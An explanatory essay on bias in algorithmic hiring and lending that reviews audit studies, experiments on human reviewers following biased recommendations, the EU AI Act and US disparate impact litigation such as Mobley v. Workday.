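For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 invented applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Each job received four pairs of applications. One application in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or roughly 870 fewer contacts across the experiment.

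The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. The researchers identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected about one of these to be a false alarm. Men and women had the same chance of contact on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

Gao and colleagues also used four pairs per job in their audit of language models. The gap they found for GPT-3.5-turbo, 2.12 points in favour of white names, is almost the same as the employers' gap, and several later models had no detectable gap. A company with typical recruiters might therefore treat names more equally if it switched to one of those later models. But few companies are typical, and a model with a one-point gap would narrow the gap at a company whose recruiters have a five-point gap and introduce one where recruiters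 have none. An employer therefore needs to measure its own recruiters' gap to know what the software would change.

Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps. Central control of recruiting may make decisions more consistent, although these companies may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Following a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how people screen résumés with a biased system. They recruited 575 people online, 528 of whom provided usable data, and gave them four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with similar qualifications, while the fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who left out the unqualified candidate had to pick two candidates from one group and one from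 the other.

Participants first chose without advice and then with simulated recommendations. The table shows how often they picked two white candidates.

| Share of recommendations that favoured white candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% | 41% |
| 0% | 9% | 14% |
| About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 49% | 54% |
| About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |

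Participants reproduced the system's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was extreme. The moderate level, 75%, is realistic because the researchers based it on the preferences of three real language models. Even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it. When the system recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, they became about 45 points less likely to favour white candidates.

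These figures probably overstate how far a recruiter would follow bad advice. The four candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the recommendation without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment doesn't show that people would still follow it if a stronger candidate were available. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience.

Participants had almost no chance of spotting the bias, either, because each saw only one set of recommendations at each level. A fair system that picked two of four equal candidates at random would recommend both white candidates one time in six, so a single all-white shortlist does not prove bias. A real recruiter sees more shortlists, but this bias is a pattern across many cases, which is hard to see when reviewing them one at a time.

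Before screening any résumés, some participants took an implicit association test, the word-sorting task that researchers later adapted for language models. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), bias "dropped 13%" in this group. The paper itself supports a weaker claim. Taking the test first raised the preference for Black and Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs by about 13 points, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The overall effect depended on the status of the job, not on the system's recommendation. The test may therefore have made people's choices less stereotyped in general without making them more willing to overrule the system.

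### Learning the system's bias

A reviewer who works with a system for months may also start to judge as it does. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) began with a task in which 50 participants glanced at sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers labeled sets "sad" 65% of the time.

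The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on otherwise correct answers with a three-point bias towards "sad", its bias stayed at three points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it labelled every set "sad", because that was the best guess available.

Another 50 people then worked alongside the biased model. For each set of faces, they gave their own answer, saw the model's, and could then change theirs. They switched in 33% of the cases where the model disagreed, while people who saw another person's answers switched in 11%. The initial answers of people who worked with the model also changed, from "sad" 50% of the time before they started working with it to 61% by the last round. The group that saw another person's answers showed no such change.

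An accurate system, by contrast, improved people's judgement. In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 points raised their estimates by about two points. The two algorithms influenced people equally by the researchers' measures, but participants believed the accurate one had influenced them more.

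The experiments with faces and dots had little in common with judging job applications, but a third experiment involved a social stereotype. Participants looked at photographs of six people and picked the one most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns did not shift in this way. The researchers tested people straight after they had seen the pictures, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts.

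If recruiters drift toward the model's bias in this way, they gradually stop being an independent check on it. Retraining the model on their decisions would also teach it a version of its own bias, recorded as human judgment.

### Deferring to advice and agreeing with it

Human reviewers may defer to a system whatever it recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. They may also accept its advice mainly when it fits what they already believe, which is a form of confirmation bias and can make decisions biased even when the system is fair.

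Suppose a lender's model wrongly recommends refusing 50 good applicants from Eastside and 50 from Westside. Loan officers find a refusal in Eastside easy to believe, so they overturn only 10% of the mistakes there, compared with 40% in Westside. The lender then refuses 45 good applicants from Eastside and 30 from Westside. The officers have corrected 25 mistakes but created a gap between the two areas that the model did not have.

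People in Wilson and colleagues' study seem to have deferred to the system. For high-status jobs, the most extreme recommendations shifted people's choices by about 40 points, whether they followed the usual racial stereotype or reversed it. If people had accepted only the advice that fit the stereotype, the reversed advice should have had much less effect.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In Dutch studies of decisions about teachers, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But whatever the source, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with civil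 servants soon after the childcare benefits scandal. The scandal may have made officials more careful, or the original effect may not be reliable.

In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), an experiment with a mock predictive policing system in the Netherlands, police officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. This can be reasonable, because an experienced officer's judgement is evidence, and advice that conflicts with it deserves more suspicion. But when the intuition is a stereotype, a fair system can do little, because officers will set aside the recommendations that would have corrected them.

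The largest of these experiments found signs of both habits. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals followed the two systems equally often. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because the professionals had stronger views about nationality and tended to prefer applicants of their own.

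People's choices reflected the preferences they had stated beforehand about as strongly with a system's advice as without it. So the advice did not give them an excuse to discriminate more, but it did not restrain them either.

### Is a system easier to correct than a person?

If reviewers are unreliable, it may be better to focus on repairing the system. In *Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to prove. A recruiter who rejects a Black applicant can give another reason, and may sincerely believe it. An investigator who shows the recruiter the same file under a different name can't be sure of an honest answer. But people choose the outcome an algorithm predicts, the records it learns from and the features it uses, and an investigator can examine each choice and rerun the decision. The same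 group develops the point in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020), stressing that algorithms require a specificity that human decisions usually lack.

Two earlier cases support them. Investigators could inspect the St George's program, and the maker of the hospital software greatly reduced its bias by changing the label. A training course for doctors would probably not have had such a quick and measurable effect.

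The argument fits language models less well. A hospital's risk score has a stated label that investigators can criticise, but a general assistant that reads a CV has no such label, and the reasons it writes may leave out what influenced its decision. Investigators can still rerun its decisions with the names changed, but they learn less about why the answers differ, and a change to the prompt can make their results out of date.

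Kleinberg and colleagues accept that these benefits depend on requirements that give investigators what they need. A system that investigators can't examine in practice has none of these advantages over a recruiter, and access is often the obstacle. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection. Obermeyer and colleagues could study the hospital software because a hospital had its scores and records, and the journalists in Amsterdam had to ask city staff to run their tests. Wilson and colleagues simulated their hiring system because they had no access to proprietary ones, and they report that outside fairness audits of such systems are exceedingly rare.

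Another objection is scale, since a prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants they review, while a flaw in popular software affects applicants to every company that uses it. Kline and colleagues point out that when discrimination is confined to a minority of companies, workers may be able to avoid it by applying elsewhere. Shared software could remove that option. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants. The chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is about one in ten million if their mistakes are unrelated, but one in five if they all use the same model in the same way.

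Real employers' mistakes are not independent of one another, so the contrast is less stark. One correction to shared software also reaches every customer at once, whereas regulators would have to pursue Kline and colleagues' 23 companies separately. Shared software therefore does more harm than scattered prejudice until somebody finds the flaw and the supplier has to fix it, and less harm after that.

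### Which forms of review have evidence behind them

One safeguard is to make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. Glickman and Sharot's participants did this, but they still changed a third of their answers when the model disagreed and absorbed its bias over time. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so judging first may reduce the influence without removing it. It also leaves a record of what reviewers thought before they saw the advice, which an employer needs to detect drift.

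Warning people about a system's bias did not work well in the one direct test. Gaudeul and colleagues told the professionals who used the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality. These professionals still followed it as often as others followed the fair system. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant performed, so they had a reason to ignore the warning if they thought the system was accurate. Recruiters have a similar incentive. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. In the Dutch police experiment, explanations had no effect on officers' trust in the recommendations.

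The most encouraging evidence from real work comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a CV database for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023 a recommender system has offered them a list of candidates, which they can use or skip. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 of these searches and compared qualified men's and women's chances of selection, using a ratio in which 1 means equal chances. The ratio was at most 0.699 for the system's own lists and 0.791 after recruiters reviewed them. The fairest lists came from recruiters who went through the recommendations and then searched for more candidates themselves.

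Human review did better here than in any of the experiments, but the recruiters could not have been deliberately correcting an imbalance between men and women, because Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender. The explanation is probably that they searched by different criteria from the system, which had learned from candidates' replies to earlier approaches. The recruiters also chose when to use the recommendations, often according to the industry and the difficulty of the search, so the vacancies in each group were not alike. Kaya works for Jobindex. The study is good evidence that people who can look beyond a system's list may end up with a fairer one, but weaker evidence that the order of the two steps is the reason.

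Kaya and Bogers cite earlier research in which reviewers chose from shortlists with equal numbers of men and women. Bias fell in some professions but persisted in others, where the reviewers had strong preferences. Kaya and Bogers also cite work by Dell'Acqua on recruiters who "fall asleep at the wheel", which found that experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when the system was good. An accurate system may therefore improve the average decision while making its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

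The most consistent finding is that reviewers do better when the system's advice is fair or accurate to begin with, so review is a poor substitute for testing the system. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly when the recommendations were balanced, the accurate algorithm improved people's own estimates, and the fair system reduced gender bias among the professionals.

The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation. None of these experiments tested such guidance, so an employer that writes some would have to check whether it works. It could withhold the system's advice on a random sample of applications and compare those decisions with the rest. If reviewers show the same gap between groups as the system only when they see its advice, they are just passing its bias on. The employer should also count how often reviewers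 overturn recommendations for each group, and have someone who has seen neither the advice nor the first decision judge a sample of the overturned cases.

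## What do laws and courts require?

No law requires most employers to compare their reviewers' decisions with and without a system's advice. The European Union has written requirements that address several causes of biased decisions, but it has postponed them. American law applies mainly to results, usually after a rejected applicant sues.

### The AI Act's rules on data, reviewers and feedback

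The main requirements of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. An annex lists eight areas of use, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. Three of the articles on these systems deal with bias.

| Article | What developers have to do | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | State what the data are supposed to measure | Labels that measure the wrong thing |
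| 10 | Examine the data for bias and take steps against it | Inherited stereotypes |
| 10 | Identify gaps in the data | Groups with few records, and missing outcomes |
| 14 | Let people understand and override the system, and make them aware of over-reliance | Reviewers who follow bad advice |
| 15 | Reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs | Feedback loops |

The first of these duties could have exposed the fault in the American hospital software, because the developer would have had to write down the assumption that medical costs measure medical need, and someone could then have tested it.

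To look for bias, a developer also has to know who belongs to which group, but European data protection law restricts the use of records on ethnicity or health. The 2024 text of Article 10 therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data would not work, and they have to delete the sensitive data afterwards.

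Article 10 fits language models less well. A company that builds a hiring product on another company's model can't inspect the text from which the model learned its associations. For systems that don't involve training a model, the article covers only the test data, and it is unclear whether a product that just sends instructions to another company's model counts as such a system.

Article 14 relies partly on making reviewers aware that they may over-rely on a system, which is a weak remedy. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment kept following a biased system after a warning. The article also doesn't mention the opposite habit, in which reviewers accept only advice that fits a stereotype.

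Article 15's rule on feedback covers systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. A lender that retrains its model once a year might argue that the rule doesn't apply because the model does not learn between retrainings. Article 10 partly closes this gap. It requires developers to check training data for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, and each retrained version has its own training data.

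These duties do not yet bind hiring or credit systems. They were due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 without changing them, as Mills reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028, when the Act takes full effect, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and criticizes the amendments for only delaying those demands. The delay also postpones any evidence on whether the duties work.

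Older laws apply in the meantime. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Data protection rules on automated decisions can therefore still apply when a loan officer gives the final approval but simply follows the score.

### Treatment, impact and the four-fifths rule

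American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, and the applicant must prove intent. Disparate impact requires no such proof. The Supreme Court recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991.

In a disparate impact case, the applicant first shows that a specific practice causes a significant disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

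Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rough test for the first stage. Suppose an employer's software invites 300 of 1,000 white applicants to interview (30%) and 105 of 500 Black applicants (21%). The ratio of the two rates is

21% / 30% = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The employer would have had to invite at least 120 Black applicants to reach 0.80.

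The rule's result depends on how selective the employer is. The nine-percentage-point gap in this example would pass if the rates were 90% and 81%, a ratio of 0.90. The rule can also miss real discrimination. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, employers contacted about 25% of applicants with white names and 23% of equally qualified applicants with Black names, a ratio of 0.92, which would also pass. In a very small company, though, a ratio below 0.80 may easily be due to chance, so courts also consider statistical significance.

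Disparate impact law concerns results, so it can apply to decisions shaped by a stereotype whether the stereotype came from the labels, a proxy or a language model's training text. But selection rates include only people who apply. If earlier refusals have discouraged a group from applying, the ratio between groups' selection rates won't show it.

### Can an applicant sue the company that made the software?

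*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of these rules for hiring software. Workday's customers use its software to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023 after applying for more than 100 jobs through the software without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that federal discrimination law did not cover it because it only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin rejected this argument. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and she held that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, even if a program does the work.

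Lin supported this with a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so a claim against them for intentional discrimination would fail, and unless the vendor were liable, nobody would be. The argument is strong, and it applies equally to faults that only the vendor can find.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. The claims only had to be plausible at that stage, and she gave weight to Mobley's unbroken run of rejections. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, figures that the plaintiffs attribute to a Workday witness. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every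 application had that chance, 100 applications in a row would all fail about once in 2,700 cases. But some people's chances are much lower than average, and among millions of applicants many will have such a run, so it is poor evidence of discrimination by itself, though it is a good reason to examine the data.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants over 40 join the age claim because the complaint plausibly described a uniform policy affecting them all, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring age claims based on disparate impact, according to HR Dive, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that they can't. Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court then refused to let Workday appeal early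 on this point.

On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law could cover Workday's screening even when the applicant and the job are in other states, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, add that under that law Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable. Lin also allowed a claim about proxies to proceed, in which a plaintiff who has asthma and has survived cancer alleges that the software can screen people out by signs of illness such as medical leave. Lin dismissed a claim about discrimination against Asian Americans because it was added without permission.

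### Workday's defence and the missing data

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of classes of applicants. They allege that Workday trains its tools on employers' existing workforces and that the tools therefore reproduce old biases. Workday denies this. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

Workday replies that it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Two companies built the three disputed features, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also argues that there is no evidence its tools scored most of the 15,000 people in the age claim. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they had obtained did not include it.

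Workday points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. Individual stories therefore can't establish what the software did. Comparing the two groups of employers would be a useful test. If older applicants fared worse relative to younger ones at the 112 employers than at the others, and the jobs were similar, that would be evidence against the software.

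The plaintiffs would need applicant records for this, and they have had trouble getting them. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data and so did not have to hand it over. Workday could also withhold the data from its own bias tests, because its lawyers had selected that data to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise other companies to put their lawyers in charge of such tests for this reason. Workday can therefore tell the public that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from the plaintiffs.

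### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Federal agencies used to bring disparate impact cases themselves, and could demand records in ways an individual applicant can't. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to stop relying on the theory as far as possible. Late that year the Justice Department cut back its use in the rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In June 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted a plan that prioritises disparate treatment.

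On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) answered a question from the EEOC in a memo called *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The memo concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of Title VII is unconstitutional because it can make employers liable for unequal results regardless of their likely intent. CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026) explains that, under the memo's narrower reading, employers need only show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. The memo also rejects the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

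Applicants would have to identify an alternative that is equally effective, including in cost, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Developers can often find a less discriminatory model by training many and comparing them. A rejected applicant can't do that without the employer's data, so this requirement would be especially hard to meet in cases about software.

The memo does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* notes that employers' duties under Title VII still depend on the statute and existing case law. Lin's June ruling came 13 days after the memo. For now, the DOJ's retreat from disparate impact liability mainly changes who has to bring the cases.

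### What states and cities have added

HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) notes that state and local laws on disparate impact also remain in force. Some states have extended theirs. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026) reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, stops employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Lin had reached much the same conclusion under federal law, so the Connecticut rule may clarify the law more than it extends protection.

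New York City has the longest record of requiring bias audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The law does not require employers to correct the gaps an audit finds. Audits also do not have to cover age or disability, so they could miss two of the three kinds of discrimination Mobley alleges.

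Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues searched for audits by 391 employers and found 18. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that carry substantial weight in a decision, and each employer judges whether its own tool qualifies. Violations can cost up to $1,500 a day, but in December 2025 the state comptroller found that enforcement was weak. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

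Even a complete audit can mislead. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) cites Stanford research showing that a tool can pass on its overall figures and still systematically screen out some groups. Suppose one employer's version selects 40% of white applicants and 20% of Black applicants, and another's does the reverse. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two employers, the tool selects 30% of each group overall, a perfect ratio.

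California's rules, in force since October 2025, give employers a stronger reason to test their automated systems for bias. The rules apply the state's discrimination law to these systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. In a lawsuit, the quality of an employer's bias testing, or the lack of any, is relevant evidence. An employer that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them, which discourages the secrecy that the *Mobley* order allows.

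Colorado passed a broader law in 2024, requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in lending and healthcare as well as hiring. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026, so the delay provided no evidence about whether such a duty works. Summaries of the 2024 version may be out of date, so companies should check the current text.

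### When a repair may itself be discrimination

Many ways of fixing a biased model require knowing which group each person belongs to, and American law restricts the use of that information. The legal question is when a fix treats an individual differently because of race or sex.

| Repair | When it uses group membership | Legal risk in American hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a better label | Only to check the results | Low |
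| Choosing among equally accurate models | Only to compare the models | Disputed |
| Reweighting past cases | During training | Disputed |
| Separate cut-offs | In each decision | High |
| An exploration bonus that counts race | In each decision | High |

In 1991 Congress banned employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that set a lower cut-off for one group to equalise error rates would almost certainly break this rule.

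On the disputed repairs, both sides cite the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black ones. The court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

Opponents of group-conscious repair think a developer commits the same wrong by rejecting a model because of the racial pattern in its results. The Justice Department argues that the EEOC's guidelines pressured employers into racial discrimination. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026) reports that the department's June memo also concludes that encouraging employers to adopt race-conscious preferences violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. If an applicant would have been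 accepted under the first model but is rejected under the repaired one, she can argue that she lost her place because of other people's race.

Defenders reply that nobody is entitled to the first model a company trains. The court in *Ricci* said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The law professor Pauline Kim argues on similar grounds, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), that many ways of removing bias from a model are not disparate treatment. The firefighters in *Ricci* had already taken their exam and had results to lose, but applicants have none while a model is still in development.

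The defenders have the better case when a company uses group data to find a faulty label or to choose between equally accurate models, because the finished model then applies one rule to everyone. Their case for reweighting is weaker if the original records were correct. Reweighting then moves predictions away from the true rates because of group membership, and in Ionescu and colleagues' simulation it harmed some of the patients it was meant to help.

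European law permits some positive action for disadvantaged groups, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice struck down an automatic preference for equally qualified women. Being allowed to use sensitive data to correct bias therefore does not entitle a developer to favour a group in each decision.

The American dispute may discourage employers from looking for bias. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the June memo complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing. Not testing also carries legal risk, because several recent language models slightly favour Black or female applicants. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups need no more evidence than anyone else to bring a discrimination claim. An employer that never tests won't know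 whether its model has such a preference, though it is unclear whether an unintended preference would count as disparate treatment.

### Faults that fall outside the rules

Neither legal system requires anyone to check whether a model looks for evidence against its first guess. Suppose a lender's assistant demands bank statements from most Eastside applicants and few Westside ones. Disparate impact law may apply if this leads to more refusals in Eastside. But if the extra demands only delay applicants or add minor faults to their files, a comparison of approval rates will not reveal the unequal treatment.

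None of these laws requires a lender to find out whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Article 10 requires developers to identify gaps in their data and consider how to address them, but it doesn't require experimental loans. The four-fifths rule can't show whether a refusal was mistaken.

A prediction that causes its own outcome can even help the defence. If a bank charges borrowers in one district more, and the higher price causes more of them to miss payments, the bank can present the missed payments as proof that its prices reflect real risk. To rebut this, a challenger would have to estimate how many borrowers would have missed payments at the standard rate.

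Predictive policing has some of the weakest legal coverage, even though researchers have studied feedback loops most closely there. The AI Act's list of high-risk police systems mostly covers tools that assess individuals, so software that ranks neighbourhoods appears to fall outside it. In the United States, many police forces receive federal money, and the rules that the Justice Department cut back in 2025 had allowed the government to challenge their practices without proving that they intended to discriminate.
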